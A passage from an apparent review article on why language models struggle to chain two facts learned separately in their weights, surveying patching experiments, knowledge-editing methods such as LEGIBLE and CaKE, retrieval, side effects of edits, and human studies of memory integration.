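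When Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the bridge entity first appeared at about layer 9 of 32 on average, and the answer at about layer 14. The other models showed the same order. One would expect this order if the model looks up the singer first and then uses him to look up the spouse.

If timing causes the failures, the bridge entity should appear at a later layer when a model answers incorrectly. The evidence is mixed. In Llama 3 8B, it appeared three layers later on average, but in three of the six models the difference was less than one layer, and in two of those three it appeared slightly earlier.

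Successful and failed attempts differed more clearly in when information moved from "Imagine" to the end of the prompt. In three models, including Llama 3 8B, it moved on average after the bridge entity appeared when the model succeeded, but before then when the model failed. In failed attempts, the model may therefore have started the second lookup before retrieving the person whose spouse it had to find. However, Biran and colleagues counted any change in a wrong answer as a sign that information had moved, so they may have detected something other than the bridge entity.

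They then used back-patching, which copies later hidden states into earlier layers so that the model has more layers left in which to finish. This corrected 32% to 66% of the failures, depending on the model and the token.

These figures are a best case because Biran and colleagues counted a failure as corrected if any choice of layers produced the right answer, and a 32-layer model offers 496 choices at each token. They note that back-patching isn't practical for answering questions, because nobody knows in advance which layers to choose.

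Back-patching also can't show that timing was the problem, because running a hidden state through the same layers again could help whether the model recalled the bridge entity too late, too weakly, or in an unsuitable form.

Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025) found in *Back Attention* that the late layers hold some of the information the second hop needs. They tested Llama 2 7B on 568 questions about people, such as "Mozart's mother's spouse is", and compared three candidate answers. The model ranked the correct answer (Leopold) highest 52% of the time, the bridge entity (Maria, the mother) 42%, and the equivalent of Mozart's own spouse (Constanze) 5%.

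In Yu and colleagues' explanation, the hidden state at "mother" can't reflect the later word "spouse", so in the late layers it is already close to producing "Maria". When the end of the prompt draws on that state at around layer 28, the remaining layers raise the probability of "Leopold" but raise that of "Maria" more. They say this partly agrees with the timing explanation. The second lookup does start late, but it fails because the bridge entity competes with the answer, not because the late layers lack the fact.

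The order of the hops is also less strict in longer chains. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, decoded hidden states from GPT-J and Llama 3 8B on MQuAKE questions that the models answered correctly. On four-hop questions, Llama's final answer was first detectable around layer 4, at the end of the prompt, while the first bridge entity was first detectable between layers 5 and 6, at its own position. A model working strictly one hop at a time couldn't have the answer before the first bridge entity.

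Liu and colleagues conclude that models recall many related entities at once in their early layers and select among them later. They think back-patching works by strengthening recall that was too weak the first time. A remembered association between the question and its answer could also make the answer appear early. Liu and colleagues didn't see the answer appear out of order on two-hop questions, so their results don't contradict the order Biran and colleagues observed.

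### Storing the facts in the right order

Balesni and colleagues tested the timing explanation on the invented couples, such as Russ and Hay. They reasoned that if fine-tuning stores facts evenly across the layers, the first fact of a pair will be in an earlier layer than the second about half the time. If timing were the only problem, accuracy should then be about 50%, or higher if the models store some facts in more than one place. The actual accuracy was no better than guessing, so most of the failures must have another cause.

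The researchers also tried to make Llama 3 8B do the two lookups in the right order. They taught it who married whom by training only roughly the first 12 layers, then taught it the birthplaces by training only the next 12. They then trained all the layers on the two-hop practice questions, and went through the whole sequence twice. The loss on the test questions fell slightly but stayed close to chance.

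This second test does not fully test the prediction, because training in stages also made the model worse at recalling single facts and at answering with written reasoning. Feng and colleagues' results also suggest that the second facts may have needed to be in even later layers.

Balesni and colleagues next tried to make the model identify the bridge entity. They added a second term to the training loss, which applied to the hidden state at layer 10 where the question finishes describing the bridge entity:

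total loss = loss on the answer + c × loss on the bridge entity

One version of the bridge loss was low when the logit lens gave "Hay" a high probability, and the other was low when the hidden state pointed in the same direction as the vector for the token "Hay". The constant c is the weight on the bridge loss.

Neither version helped, but neither taught the model to identify the bridge entity for new questions. The bridge loss fell to zero on the training questions but stayed close to chance on the test questions. The model had learned to produce the right bridge entities for the couples in its training questions, but not for Russ. The experiment therefore doesn't show what would happen if the model did identify Hay. Balesni and colleagues also point out that the extra loss didn't reward using the bridge entity in a second lookup.

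### Place

Dai and colleagues looked for new facts inside models they had fine-tuned on biomedical and academic databases. Their method, self-patching, resembles back-patching but can copy a hidden state to a later layer as well as an earlier one. To answer the question "Which drug targets the genes or proteins expressed in the embryo?", the model has to start from "embryo". The researchers copied the hidden state at that word from each layer to every other layer and checked whether the model's answer became correct.

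Dai and colleagues used self-patching throughout training to see when a fact becomes usable. Moving hidden states rarely helped before the models had memorized the facts. They then looked at the training runs that eventually led to a correct answer. When the model had just memorized the facts, at least one move already made the right answer its first choice in 73% of the Llama 3.1 8B runs and 63% of the Qwen2.5 7B runs, compared with only 12% and 5% without any move.

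With further training, more and more moves worked, until the model succeeded without one. In the runs that failed, this increase stopped partway. Dai and colleagues think this happens because a model that recalls its facts perfectly has almost no loss left to reduce, so further training hardly changes it.

They also applied the method to the six models that had learned 1,000 facts at once.

| Facts | Chaining accuracy | With the best move for each question |
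|---|---|---|
| Biomedical | 8–18% | 32–54% |
| Academic | 5–8% | 18–31% |

Moving the hidden state made the models 2.2 to 6.2 times as accurate without adding any information. Dai and colleagues conclude that the models had stored the facts, but not in a place where the layers that chain facts could use them.

These gains also rely on hindsight, because a question counted as recovered if any pair of layers worked. Qwen2.5 7B has 28 layers, which gives 784 possible pairs. Dai and colleagues call the result an upper bound.

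As a control, they inserted the hidden state from an unrelated question. This raised Qwen2.5 7B from 12% to 19%, while inserting the question's own state raised it to 50%. But they put the unrelated state only into the layer it came from, which allowed 28 attempts per question instead of 784. The larger number of attempts could explain some of the gap between 19% and 50%.

A second control is more convincing. In about 500 runs where the same model had memorized its facts but couldn't chain them, moving the hidden state at the starting entity recovered 64% of the answers, while moving it at a random token recovered 14%.

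The useful states came from both early and late layers, and they worked when moved to the middle ones. The timing explanation fits the late states but not the early ones, because moving a state forward skips layers and so gives the model less computation. Dai and colleagues infer that the needed information doesn't appear too late. They don't explain why an early state would work better if it skips some of the layers before the middle ones.

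### Form

Balesni and colleagues suggest a different reason for the failure with Russ and Hay. When the model learns that Russ is married to Hay, it learns to produce "Hay" as an answer. When it learns that Hay was born in Showing, it learns to respond to "Hay" in a question. A two-hop question requires the same hidden state to serve both purposes, and a state that works well for producing the word "Hay" may work poorly for looking up facts about her. Written reasoning avoids the problem because the model writes "Hay" and then reads it.

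Small models trained from scratch do show this weakness. The upper layers of Zhang and colleagues' model learned to output a recalled entity instead of looking up a second fact about it. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (Lin, Chen and Xu, 2025) found that small models couldn't use a recalled bridge entity as an input until training also taught them to map each bridge entity to itself.

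Shi tested the idea in larger models with edited facts, such as one that changed Yulia Lipnitskaya's citizenship from Russian to Latvian. The model then needed a second fact from pretraining to name her country's official language.

Shi first measured when a model needs the bridge entity. In the unedited model, Shi replaced the hidden state at the end of a phrase such as "the country of citizenship of Yulia Lipnitskaya" with the state the model has when it reads the country's name in a plain sentence, "This is about Russia". In Qwen2.5 7B, inserting the new state at layers 2 to 10 raised accuracy on a set of test chains from 6% to about 20%, but inserting it in a late layer hardly helped. Accuracy was 34% when the question included the country's name.

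Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) had found a similar pattern in *Patchscopes*, using 46 two-hop questions. Hidden states worked best when inserted at layers 6 to 16 of a 13-billion-parameter model. They suggest that the model has already processed the second relation by the late layers, so a bridge entity inserted there can't affect the result.

Shi blocked attention to the bridge entity from a given layer onward to find out when the model stops using it. Qwen2.5 kept almost all of its correct answers when the block began at layer 24 of 28. Blocking from the early layers removed only 40–48% of the correct answers in the three models tested, so many of the remaining correct answers probably came from shortcuts or from information elsewhere in the question.

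The bridge entity should therefore be in place from the early or middle layers until layer 24. After fine-tuning, it mostly wasn't. Shi compared the hidden state at the end of the phrase, h, with the state e that the unedited model has when it reads the new entity's name:

distance = ‖h − e‖² ÷ ‖e‖²

At layer 24, the bridge's typical distance to the new entity, such as Latvia, rose from 0.70 before fine-tuning to 0.79 after it. The bridge was closer to the new entity than to the old one in only 38% of the questions, up from 23%. The edited model could output that Lipnitskaya was Latvian, but in the middle of a longer question it usually still represented her country as Russia.

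Finally, Shi replaced only the state at the end of the phrase, using the one for the new entity. On 213 questions, this raised Qwen2.5's accuracy from 21–28%, depending on how it had learned the fact, to 54–55%. Inserting the state for the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 20% accuracy in any of the three models.

| Model | Edited fact, bridge replaced | Original facts | Original facts, bridge replaced |
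|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 54–55% | 51% | 68% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35–45% | 43% | 57% |
| Qwen3 8B | 45–51% | 45% | 58% |

With the right bridge entity in place, the edited models did about as well as the unedited models did with their original facts, so fine-tuning hadn't damaged the second lookup. The last column shows that the same replacement also helps with facts from pretraining.

This is a cleaner test than back-patching or self-patching, because it doesn't search hundreds of layer pairs for one that works. But the inserted state comes from a sentence that names Latvia, so the test shows that the model can do the second hop when it is given the result of the first.

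The experiment also doesn't distinguish between a bridge entity in the wrong form and one in the wrong place. A bridge in the wrong form would represent Latvia in a way the next lookup can't use. Shi mostly found that the bridge still represented Russia, which could equally mean that the new fact never reached that part of the question. The wrong answers give more support to the form explanation, since between 25% and 56% of them were the bridge entity itself.

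Another test counts against the simplest version of the form explanation. Shi asked Qwen2.5 two-hop questions that depended on who wrote well-known works. Accuracy rose from 27% to 39% when Shi replaced the model's state at the end of a description like "the person who wrote [work]" with its state for the author's name. If the two states differed only in format, a single conversion should work for every author. But when Shi fitted a linear conversion on half the authors, it didn't help with the other half. The right conversion may be more complicated, or the model may not have recalled the author at that point.

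### Why facts in the prompt avoid these problems

When both facts are in the prompt, the name of the bridge entity is already in the text, so the model doesn't need several layers to recall it. Once the model has found the bridge entity, attention can retrieve the second fact from the text in any later layer. Timing still matters for long chains, because each hop uses up layers.

Layer order matters less for a fact in the prompt, because its tokens have hidden states in every layer and later tokens can attend to them in all of those layers. A fact stored in the weights can be used for the second lookup only if the layers that store it come after the model has recalled the entity.

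The bridge entity's form causes little trouble when both facts are supplied in context, because the same word appears in each. A model can match the two occurrences, as Guo and colleagues' three-layer model does, without converting the answer from the first lookup into a query for the second.

These advantages remain if the prompt contains only the first fact, since the model still reads the bridge entity there. All three problems can return if the prompt contains only the second fact.

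### Where the explanations agree and conflict

In all three explanations, the failure occurs between the two lookups. Biran and colleagues, Dai and colleagues, and Shi all improved accuracy by changing a hidden state near the end of the first-hop description, and the last two found that inserting a state in the late layers helps little. But they tested different kinds of facts and inserted different states.

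| Study | Facts | Inserted state | Choice of layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biran and colleagues | Both from pretraining | The model's own, from a later layer | Best for each question |
| Dai and colleagues | Both from fine-tuning | The model's own, from any layer | Best for each question |
| Shi | One from each | From a sentence naming the bridge entity | One layer where the model still uses the bridge |

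These differences may explain some of the disagreement. Pretrained facts may fail mainly because the model recalls them late or weakly. An edited fact also has to displace an old one, so it isn't surprising that the old entity persists. Most of the facts Dai and colleagues taught their models were new, so they had no old answer to displace.

The explanations could also describe the same process. If fine-tuning makes a bridge entity available mainly as an answer in the late layers, the entity would be in the wrong form, in the wrong place and too late. Moving it back to the middle layers would give the model more layers in which to convert it into a usable form. This would explain why late states help in both patching experiments, but not why early states do.

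Attempts to build on the explanations haven't settled the matter. Dai and colleagues trained models to make their middle layers resemble their late ones, which nearly doubled chaining accuracy in two Qwen models. When Shi applied the same method to edited facts, accuracy was lower than after ordinary fine-tuning.

### When both facts are invented

None of the explanations fully accounts for the failure with Russ, Hay and Showing. The timing explanation predicts far more success than the models had. The form explanation on its own predicts too much failure, because Llama learned "Scala" as an answer the same way it learned "Hay", yet it could sometimes go on to name Scala's creator.

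Practice during pretraining could explain this difference, as Feng and colleagues' results also suggest. Lin and colleagues propose that copying and restating text is part of how models learn to treat a word they produce and a word they read as the same thing. A model has often copied and restated "Scala", but has almost never done so with "Hay" as the name of a particular person.

Where the second fact is stored may also be part of the problem, as it was in small models trained from scratch. Pretraining may have stored facts about Scala in both early and late layers, while a few dozen training examples about Hay may have stored her birthplace where the model can retrieve it only when her name is written in the text.

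Shi's method could help separate these possibilities. Those experiments used only bridge entities the model already knew, but the same replacement could be tried with Hay, by inserting the hidden state from "This is about Hay" at the end of "Russ's spouse". If the model then answered "Showing", it would have stored the second fact in a usable place, and the problem would be how it recalls Hay. If it still failed, the problem would be at least partly with the second fact. Nobody appears to have run this test.

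## Ways to make stored facts usable together

Looped transformers change the model's architecture so that it can use the same layers for both lookups. Most other fixes keep the standard architecture and change the training text, the hidden states the model is trained to produce, or the prompt.

### Training on more text

The simplest fix is to add the missing conclusions to the training data. Lampinen and colleagues had a language model write them in two ways. In the local method, they gave the model one sentence at a time and asked for rephrasings and reversals. For example, the model should turn "trillips are taller than zax" into "zax are shorter than trillips". In the global method, they put the whole training set in the prompt, followed by one of its documents, and asked for every consequence of that document. Only the global method can connect facts from different documents.

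Fine-tuning Gemini 1.5 Flash on the original documents and the added text together worked much better than ordinary fine-tuning. On the syllogisms and many of the questions about invented categories, it even beat putting the facts in the prompt.

That seems odd, because the added text came from a model reading the same facts in its prompt. One reason may be that this model worked through the documents one at a time, while a model answering a test question had to find the relevant facts in a long prompt. Lampinen and colleagues also suggest that fine-tuning makes the nonsense words more familiar. The global method generally did slightly better than the local one. Neither did well on categories with only one fact in the articles.

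The added text helped more when each sentence was a separate training example. Lampinen and colleagues think that if a document states a fact twice, the first statement makes the second easy to predict, so the model learns little from the second.

These gains don't show that the model learned to chain stored facts. If the added text says that all troff are yomp, the model can answer by recalling that one sentence. The chaining happened earlier, when both facts were in a prompt. Someone also has to decide in advance which conclusions to write out, and there can be many. An invented world of 10,000 people with 17 relations each, like the one Johnston and colleagues used, has 170,000 single facts but 2.89 million two-hop answers.

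Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *CaKE*, tried to give the model practice without writing out the answers. For each edited fact, a language model writes questions that require the fact but combine it with arbitrary details. Suppose an edit makes someone a citizen of Japan. In one practice question, this person wears green, two others wear red and blue, and the task is to give the citizenship of the person in green. In another, a book mentions Japan on page 6 and China on page 72, and the task is to give the page that mentions the person's country.

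The first question supplies its first hop in the prompt (prompt-first) and the second question supplies its second hop (memory-first), so neither requires the model to recall two stored facts in a row.

With this practice, Llama 3 8B answered 57% of MQuAKE's multi-hop questions correctly, compared with 28% after fine-tuning on the bare facts. Qwen 2.5 7B improved from 25% to 61%. The advantage was smaller for a Llama model with 70 billion weights, which scored 65% with the practice questions and 53% without.

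### Learning from a model that has read the fact

A model with a fact in its prompt can also act as a teacher for a copy without it. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (Gao, Kujanpää et al., 2026) starts with a short story about a new fact, for example that Robert Sterling is now the CEO of McDonald's. The model lists related facts it already knows, such as the company's slogan, and writes questions that combine them with the new one. One question is about the slogan of the company Robert Sterling leads. An automatic filter removes questions that the model could answer without the new fact.

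The teacher answers each question with the story in its prompt. The student usually sees only the question, and training minimizes

D(p(r | c, q) ‖ p′(r | q))

where c is the story, q is the question and r is the response. p and p′ are the probabilities that the teacher and student give to the response, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two agree.

Gao and colleagues tested Qwen3 32B on FictBio, a set of realistic changes such as new company heads and government officials. The new people are invented. The table shows accuracy without written reasoning.

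| Training | Questions that use new facts | Questions that use two or three new facts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 86.5% | 36.5% |
| Teacher, with single-fact questions | 88.7% | 62.5% |
| Teacher, with multi-hop questions | 93.8% | 71.9% |

Even ordinary fine-tuning scores high in the first column, probably because most of these questions end in a new fact. Shi found that AlphaEdit fails mainly on such questions, and it scored only 4%.

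The second column is more surprising, since Balesni and colleagues' models did no better than chance with two new facts. But FictBio's facts concern real countries and companies, which the model has probably practiced using as bridge entities. Having a teacher at all also accounted for most of the improvement (26 percentage points), while the multi-hop questions added 9 points.

New facts often arrive several at a time in a passage. In *Hybrid-Policy Self-Editing for Composable Unstructured Knowledge Editing*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested seven methods for editing facts from passages into Qwen 2.5 7B. With the best method, the edited model answered only 32% of multi-hop questions correctly. In one case, the model was edited with passages in which Louis XV practiced Christian Science and Ibn Saud founded it. When asked who founded Louis XV's religion, the model wrote about French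 Catholicism.

Liu and colleagues also use a teacher that has read the passage, but their student writes its own answers and the teacher corrects them token by token. This gave no consistent gain at first. A student that hasn't learned the new facts tends to write about something else, so the teacher has little to correct. In their revised method, the teacher supplies the next token when it assigns that token a high probability and the student assigns it a much lower one. They report improvements on four models.

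### Composition or more answers

A model can score higher on MQuAKE because it has become better at chaining facts or only because it has become better at stating the new fact. Shi's split of the questions helps to distinguish the two, because stating the new fact isn't enough when the model must use it to reach an older one.

Shi found that CaKE did about as well as ordinary fine-tuning on the 213 questions that depend on an edited fact. Three models scored 27–34% with CaKE and 30% without it. A version of Gao and colleagues' method scored 34–38%, well below the 51–54% the unedited models scored with their original facts.

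CaKE's lead was also small when Shi included questions that end in an edited fact. Qwen 2.5 7B scored 75% on all the two-hop questions after CaKE, compared with 71% after ordinary fine-tuning. Shi's ordinary fine-tuning included six paraphrases of each fact, while Yao and colleagues compared CaKE with training on the bare fact, so some of the gain they measured may have come from paraphrasing.

The test was less fair to Gao and colleagues because Shi used models with 7 to 8 billion weights and about five practice questions per edit, whereas the original experiments used models with 32 and 70 billion weights. It's still reasonable to conclude that practice text mostly teaches smaller models to state a fact in more situations and does little to help them use it as a bridge to another fact.

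### Training the hidden states directly

Dai and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning stores facts outside the layers that chain them. Their repair, layer-wise self-distillation, trains the middle layers to resemble the late ones:

loss = loss on the answer + λ × average of ‖h_mid − h_late‖² ÷ ‖h_late‖²

The average is over the tokens of the starting entity, such as "embryo". h_mid is the hidden state halfway through the layers, h_late is the state three quarters of the way through, and λ sets how much the match counts. Training treats the late state as fixed, so this term changes only the layers up to the halfway point. The term doesn't require any two-hop questions.

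The table shows how often models chained biomedical facts correctly when Dai and colleagues taught them 1,000 facts at once.

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | With layer matching |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 8.5% | 16.6% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 9.6% | 18.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8.9% | 10.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13.2% | 15.7% |

The models still recalled about 98% of the single facts. Applying the same loss to the tokens just before the entity gave no gain, so the benefit depends on where the loss is applied.

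Whether a layer is matched to an earlier or a later one matters less than the diagnosis might suggest. In pilot runs on the larger Qwen model, training layer 18 to resemble the earlier layer 11 raised accuracy from 10% to 16%, compared with 19% when it was matched to the later layer 27. Early layers may also hold useful information, as the patching experiments suggested. But matching layer 18 to layer 9 left the model able to recall only 26% of the facts, so the method is sensitive to the choice of layers.

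Shi's method, LEGIBLE, gives the bridge a different target. After an ordinary edit that makes Yulia Lipnitskaya a citizen of Latvia, the phrase "the country of citizenship of Yulia Lipnitskaya" usually still represents Russia in the middle of a question. LEGIBLE trains the hidden state at the end of that phrase to match the one the unedited model has when it reads "Latvia" in "This is about Latvia". The full loss is

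L = L_LM + w(L_read + L_keep)

L_read = ‖h(s) − e(o)‖² ÷ ‖e(o)‖²

L_keep = average over s′ of ‖h(s′) − h₀(s′)‖² ÷ ‖h₀(s′)‖²

L_LM is the usual language-modeling loss on the edited sentence and its paraphrases, which teaches the model to state the fact. In L_read, s is Lipnitskaya and o is Latvia. h(s) is the edited model's state at the end of the phrase, and e(o) is the unedited model's state for Latvia.

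L_keep prevents the edit from spreading by penalizing any change in how the model represents the countries of citizenship of three other people, s′. Here h₀ is the state before the edit, and the weight w is 3. The model generates the wording of the phrases, and the training data contains no two-hop questions.

Shi applies L_read and L_keep at the layer after which the model no longer needs the bridge, which is layer 24 of 28 in Qwen2.5 7B. Applying them at layer 10, where the model starts to use the bridge, worked less well because the state drifted back in later layers.

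On questions that depend on an edited fact, LEGIBLE scored 71% with Qwen2.5 7B, 62% with Llama 3 8B and 63% with Qwen3 8B, higher than the unedited models scored with their original facts. Under Shi's stricter scoring, it scored 45–53%, still above the unedited models' 30–37%.

LEGIBLE also helped on Balesni and colleagues' questions linking invented people to real things, such as who created Nadia's favorite language. With 20 facts taught at once, Llama scored 49% with LEGIBLE and 17% with ordinary fine-tuning. LEGIBLE achieved about 70% of the possible improvement, while ordinary fine-tuning achieved about 15%.

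### What LEGIBLE's success depends on

Shi also varied the target for the bridge while keeping the rest of the method the same. Targets based on the vector the model uses to output "Latvia", or the one it uses for "Latvia" as input, gave 22–27%, slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning. Using the state of a model about to copy the name from its prompt gave 49–67%. Shi found that this state also resembles the one the model has when it reads the name. The same state can therefore be used both to produce a name and to look up facts about it, which is evidence against the idea that the two uses always conflict.

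One of the failed targets was the state at the end of the bridge phrase, which Shi took from a prompt that also stated the new fact. Training on this target gave only 25–32%, although models can usually use a fact stated in the prompt. When the prompt states the fact, attention may take the entity directly from the sentence that names it, so the bridge phrase may never need to represent the entity.

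LEGIBLE can make facts the model already knew easier to chain, which helps explain how edited facts can do better than original ones. When Shi used it to retrain Qwen on its own facts, accuracy on two-hop questions with new second hops and new wording rose from 75% to 89%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same text lowered it to 57%. But LEGIBLE doesn't give the model a general ability to chain facts. Retraining 120 facts of one relation barely changed accuracy on chains through other facts of that relation (54% before, 56% after), so each fact apparently has to be retrained itself.

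The method also needs a bridge entity that the model already knows. For Latvia, the target state gives access to facts from pretraining. The unedited model has no facts about an invented person such as Hay, so the same kind of target may not help much. Shi didn't test chains of two invented facts. The largest model tested, with 14 billion weights, scored 78% on questions that rely on an edited fact, compared with 61% on its original facts and 38% after ordinary fine-tuning.

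Like Shi's patching experiments, these results suggest that the second lookup works once it receives the right bridge. They don't separate the effect of the bridge's form from the effect of its layer either, because LEGIBLE corrects the state and chooses the layer at the same time.

### Bringing the fact back into the prompt

Another option is to leave the stored fact as it is and retrieve its source text when a question needs it. In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) describe an old experiment in which rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty ignored the food and water in a maze, but went to the right place when they later needed them. The rats had learned something before they had a use for it. Lampinen and colleagues argue that models often fail to do this with their weights, and that retrieval could make up for it.

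The researchers trained small transformers from scratch, with and without retrieval. In the retrieval version, they put at least one relevant training document in the prompt, usually with some irrelevant ones, during both training and testing. They chose the documents themselves, so the model never had to search for them.

One task used 4,096 codebooks, each mapping 40 input symbols to output symbols. Some of these pairs appeared in a codebook's definition but never in a message encoded with it. The ordinary model could reproduce the definitions, and it could encode messages with the unused pairs when the definition was in its prompt. It scored close to zero without the definition in its prompt, but did very well with retrieval.

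Retrieval also let the model solve a test of reversed facts. Neither irrelevant documents nor training on more text per step produced the same benefit, so the gain came from the content of the retrieved documents.

But a model has to learn to use retrieved text. In the reversal experiment, one in eight training documents stated a fact in both directions, which taught the model to draw on earlier text in the same document. When Lampinen and colleagues removed these documents, accuracy on the held-out reversals was only about 12%, even though the model still received relevant documents throughout training. A similar change reduced accuracy on the unused codebook pairs to about 6%. Large language models probably get this practice in pretraining, because ordinary documents often refer back to things mentioned earlier.

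The codebook and reversal tests each need only one stored fact. The test closest to a two-hop question used syllogisms about invented categories, and retrieval helped less on that test. Lampinen and colleagues think this is because the training documents gave the model little practice in using its context.

Two-hop questions also make it harder to find the right text. A search for Russ may find the sentence about his marriage, but not the one about Hay's birthplace, because the question never mentions Hay. The system has to get her name from the first result before it can search for her birthplace. Zhong and colleagues' retrieval system does this by breaking a question into steps. But in tests by Yao and colleagues, it answered only 16% of MQuAKE questions correctly with Llama 3 8B and 6% with the 70-billion-weight model. It did almost as badly on the separate hops, so a real retrieval system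 can fail before it has any facts to combine.

Written reasoning also puts the stored fact in context, because the model can read the bridge entity it has just written. Yao and colleagues note that the reasoning steps can still be inconsistent.

### Costs and side effects

Changing the weights to improve one fact can damage others. After each edit, Shi asked questions the model had previously answered correctly. Some were about the same relation for other subjects, such as other people's citizenship, and some about unrelated facts. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5 7B.

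| Method | Questions through an edited fact | Same-relation facts kept | Unrelated facts kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 30% | 42% | 83% |
| CaKE | 27% | 39% | 82% |
| Gao and colleagues' method | 34% | 43% | 79% |
| Layer-wise self-distillation | 23% | 16% | 55% |
| AlphaEdit | 53% | 98% | 99% |
| LEGIBLE | 71% | 66% | 92% |

After ordinary fine-tuning on a single fact, the model got more than half of the same-relation questions wrong. General benchmarks can miss this kind of damage. Yao and colleagues found that CaKE left Llama 3 8B within one percentage point of its original score on four such benchmarks, including tests of math and common sense.

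AlphaEdit had almost no side effects, but it rarely worked when the edited fact was the second hop. LEGIBLE still lost about a third of the same-relation facts. On a smaller set of questions, protecting 30 other subjects instead of three raised the share of these facts it kept from 64% to 80%, with no loss in composition.

Gao and colleagues found fewer side effects in their own tests than Shi did, perhaps partly because they used a larger model. On MQuAKE, their method preserved 83% of neighboring facts in Qwen3 32B, compared with 53% for ordinary fine-tuning.

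LEGIBLE takes about 11 seconds per edit on one GPU when it trains eight edits together. Writing out consequences can take much more compute. The global method rereads the whole dataset for every document, so doubling the number of documents roughly quadruples the amount of text it reads. Retrieval doesn't change the weights, so it can't damage other facts, and nobody has to guess in advance how people will use a fact. However, it requires a search and a longer prompt for every question.

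## How people combine facts they learned separately

People can often combine two facts from memory without rereading them. Suppose someone reads that apple seeds are called pips and soon afterward reads that pips contain cyanide. If a friend later asks what apple seeds contain, they may answer "cyanide", although they never read that directly. The friend's question is a two-hop question, with pips as the bridge entity.

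The example comes from *Delta-modulated cortical alpha oscillations support new knowledge generation through memory integration* (Varga and Manns, 2021). The psychologists Patricia Bauer, Nicole Varga and their colleagues call the ability self-derivation through memory integration. They test it by presenting two related facts at different times and then asking a question that requires both.

Varga and Bauer (2017), in *Young adults self-derive and retain new factual knowledge through memory integration*, gave 31 university students 60 true but obscure sentences to read, one word at a time. Thirty formed 15 related pairs. In one pair, the students read that a popular sculpture made from a urinal is called *Fountain*, and that Duchamp's best-known work is named *Fountain*. Another 15 each came from a pair whose other sentence the student never saw, and the last 15 were distractors. Two to four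 other sentences separated the two facts in each pair, and nobody told the students that any sentences were related.

After a break of 5 to 10 minutes, the students had to complete sentences such as "Duchamp's most popular work consisted of a ___". They could take as long as they liked. If they missed a question, they tried to pick the answer from four options.

Students did much better after reading both facts than after reading an unpaired sentence, which gave them only one. This indicates that they needed both facts and were not answering from general knowledge. An earlier multiple-choice experiment by Bauer and Jackson found the same pattern. Students chose correctly 56% of the time after reading both facts and 27% of the time after reading one, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

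Students' scores ranged from 7% to 100% when they had to produce the answers themselves. In *Neural substrates of knowledge integration*, Zhang, Lochner and colleagues (2026) used a similar test with 30 questions to study whether weak electrical stimulation of the brain would help. It didn't raise average scores. The two groups that received only sham stimulation averaged 12.4 and 14.4 correct answers, or 41% and 48%. In the first of the two experiments, people who noticed that some facts were related averaged 16.3, compared with 11.5 for those who didn't. People with higher IQ scores also tended to do better.

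These averages are close to the 46% that Gemini 3 Pro scored on Greenblatt's two-hop questions without filler. But the models in such tests usually know both facts, while a person who reads 60 obscure sentences once will forget many of them.

### Forgetting a fact or failing to combine two

The compositionality gap is measured only on questions where the model has all the needed facts. The clearest human equivalent comes from a study of children. In *Going Beyond the Facts*, Bauer and San Souci (2010) read short illustrated stories to 15 four-year-olds and 15 six-year-olds. In one story, a character learned that Mauna Loa is the largest volcano in the world. In another, about 15 minutes later, the same character learned that the largest volcano in the world is in Hawaii. The children then had to say where Mauna Loa is. Each child heard both facts for one question and only one fact for each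 of two others.

| Result | Four-year-olds | Six-year-olds |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the answer after hearing both facts | 13% | 67% |
| Gave the answer after hearing one fact | 0% | 17% |
| Heard both facts, didn't give the answer, then picked it from three options | 62% | 80% |

The researchers also asked about the individual facts. Ten six-year-olds recalled both, and nine of them had answered the combined question correctly, a compositionality gap of 10%. Most of the six-year-olds who failed the combined question had forgotten at least one fact.

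Only three of the four-year-olds recalled both facts, and one of them had answered the combined question. Bauer and San Souci therefore repeated the experiment with 15 more four-year-olds, who heard each fact an extra time and practiced recalling it. This time 33% answered the combined question. Six children recalled both facts, and three of them had combined them. Across both experiments, four of the nine four-year-olds who recalled both facts had answered the combined question, a gap of 56%.

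These numbers are very small, but they suggest that young children can remember two facts and still fail to produce the answer that follows from them. The gaps may also be larger than they look, because the children answered the combined question first, and a child who has just worked out that Mauna Loa is in Hawaii will find it easier to recall both facts a few minutes later.

A comparable figure for adults is harder to find, but *Support for learning under naturalistic conditions* (Cronin-Golomb and Bauer, 2022) provides enough data for a rough estimate. Adults read three online museum exhibits and then answered questions without answer choices. Some questions required one fact from an exhibit, and others required two. For example, one exhibit said that the strawberry is also called the heart-berry, and that the Iroquois believed Sky Woman brought the strawberry to earth. The question was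 who brought the heart-berry. A third kind of question, such as what color yellow paint becomes when mixed with azurite, a blue mineral, required combining a fact from an exhibit with something the reader probably already knew.

Three groups of 30 people took the test. After each exhibit, the first group copied an unrelated poem, the second wrote down what they remembered, and the third copied what someone in the second group had written.

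| Activity after each exhibit | One new fact | Two new facts | One new fact and prior knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied a poem | 49% | 28% | 31% |
| Wrote down what they remembered | 53% | 32% | 35% |
| Copied another person's summary | 52% | 33% | 42% |

If people in the poem group remembered each fact 49% of the time, and remembering one fact made remembering the other neither more nor less likely, they would have remembered both facts for about 24% of the two-fact questions (0.49 × 0.49). They answered 28% correctly. The same calculation gives 28% and 27% for the other two groups, which scored 32% and 33%. Forgetting could therefore explain nearly all the failures on two-fact questions.

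This estimate could easily be too generous. The one-fact questions tested different facts, which may have been harder or easier to remember. Someone who remembers one fact from an exhibit is also more likely to remember another, so people probably had both facts more often than the calculation assumes. Even so, the contrast with fine-tuned models is large. Llama recalled the single facts about Russ and Hay but did no better than chance at combining them.

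### Combining a text with prior knowledge

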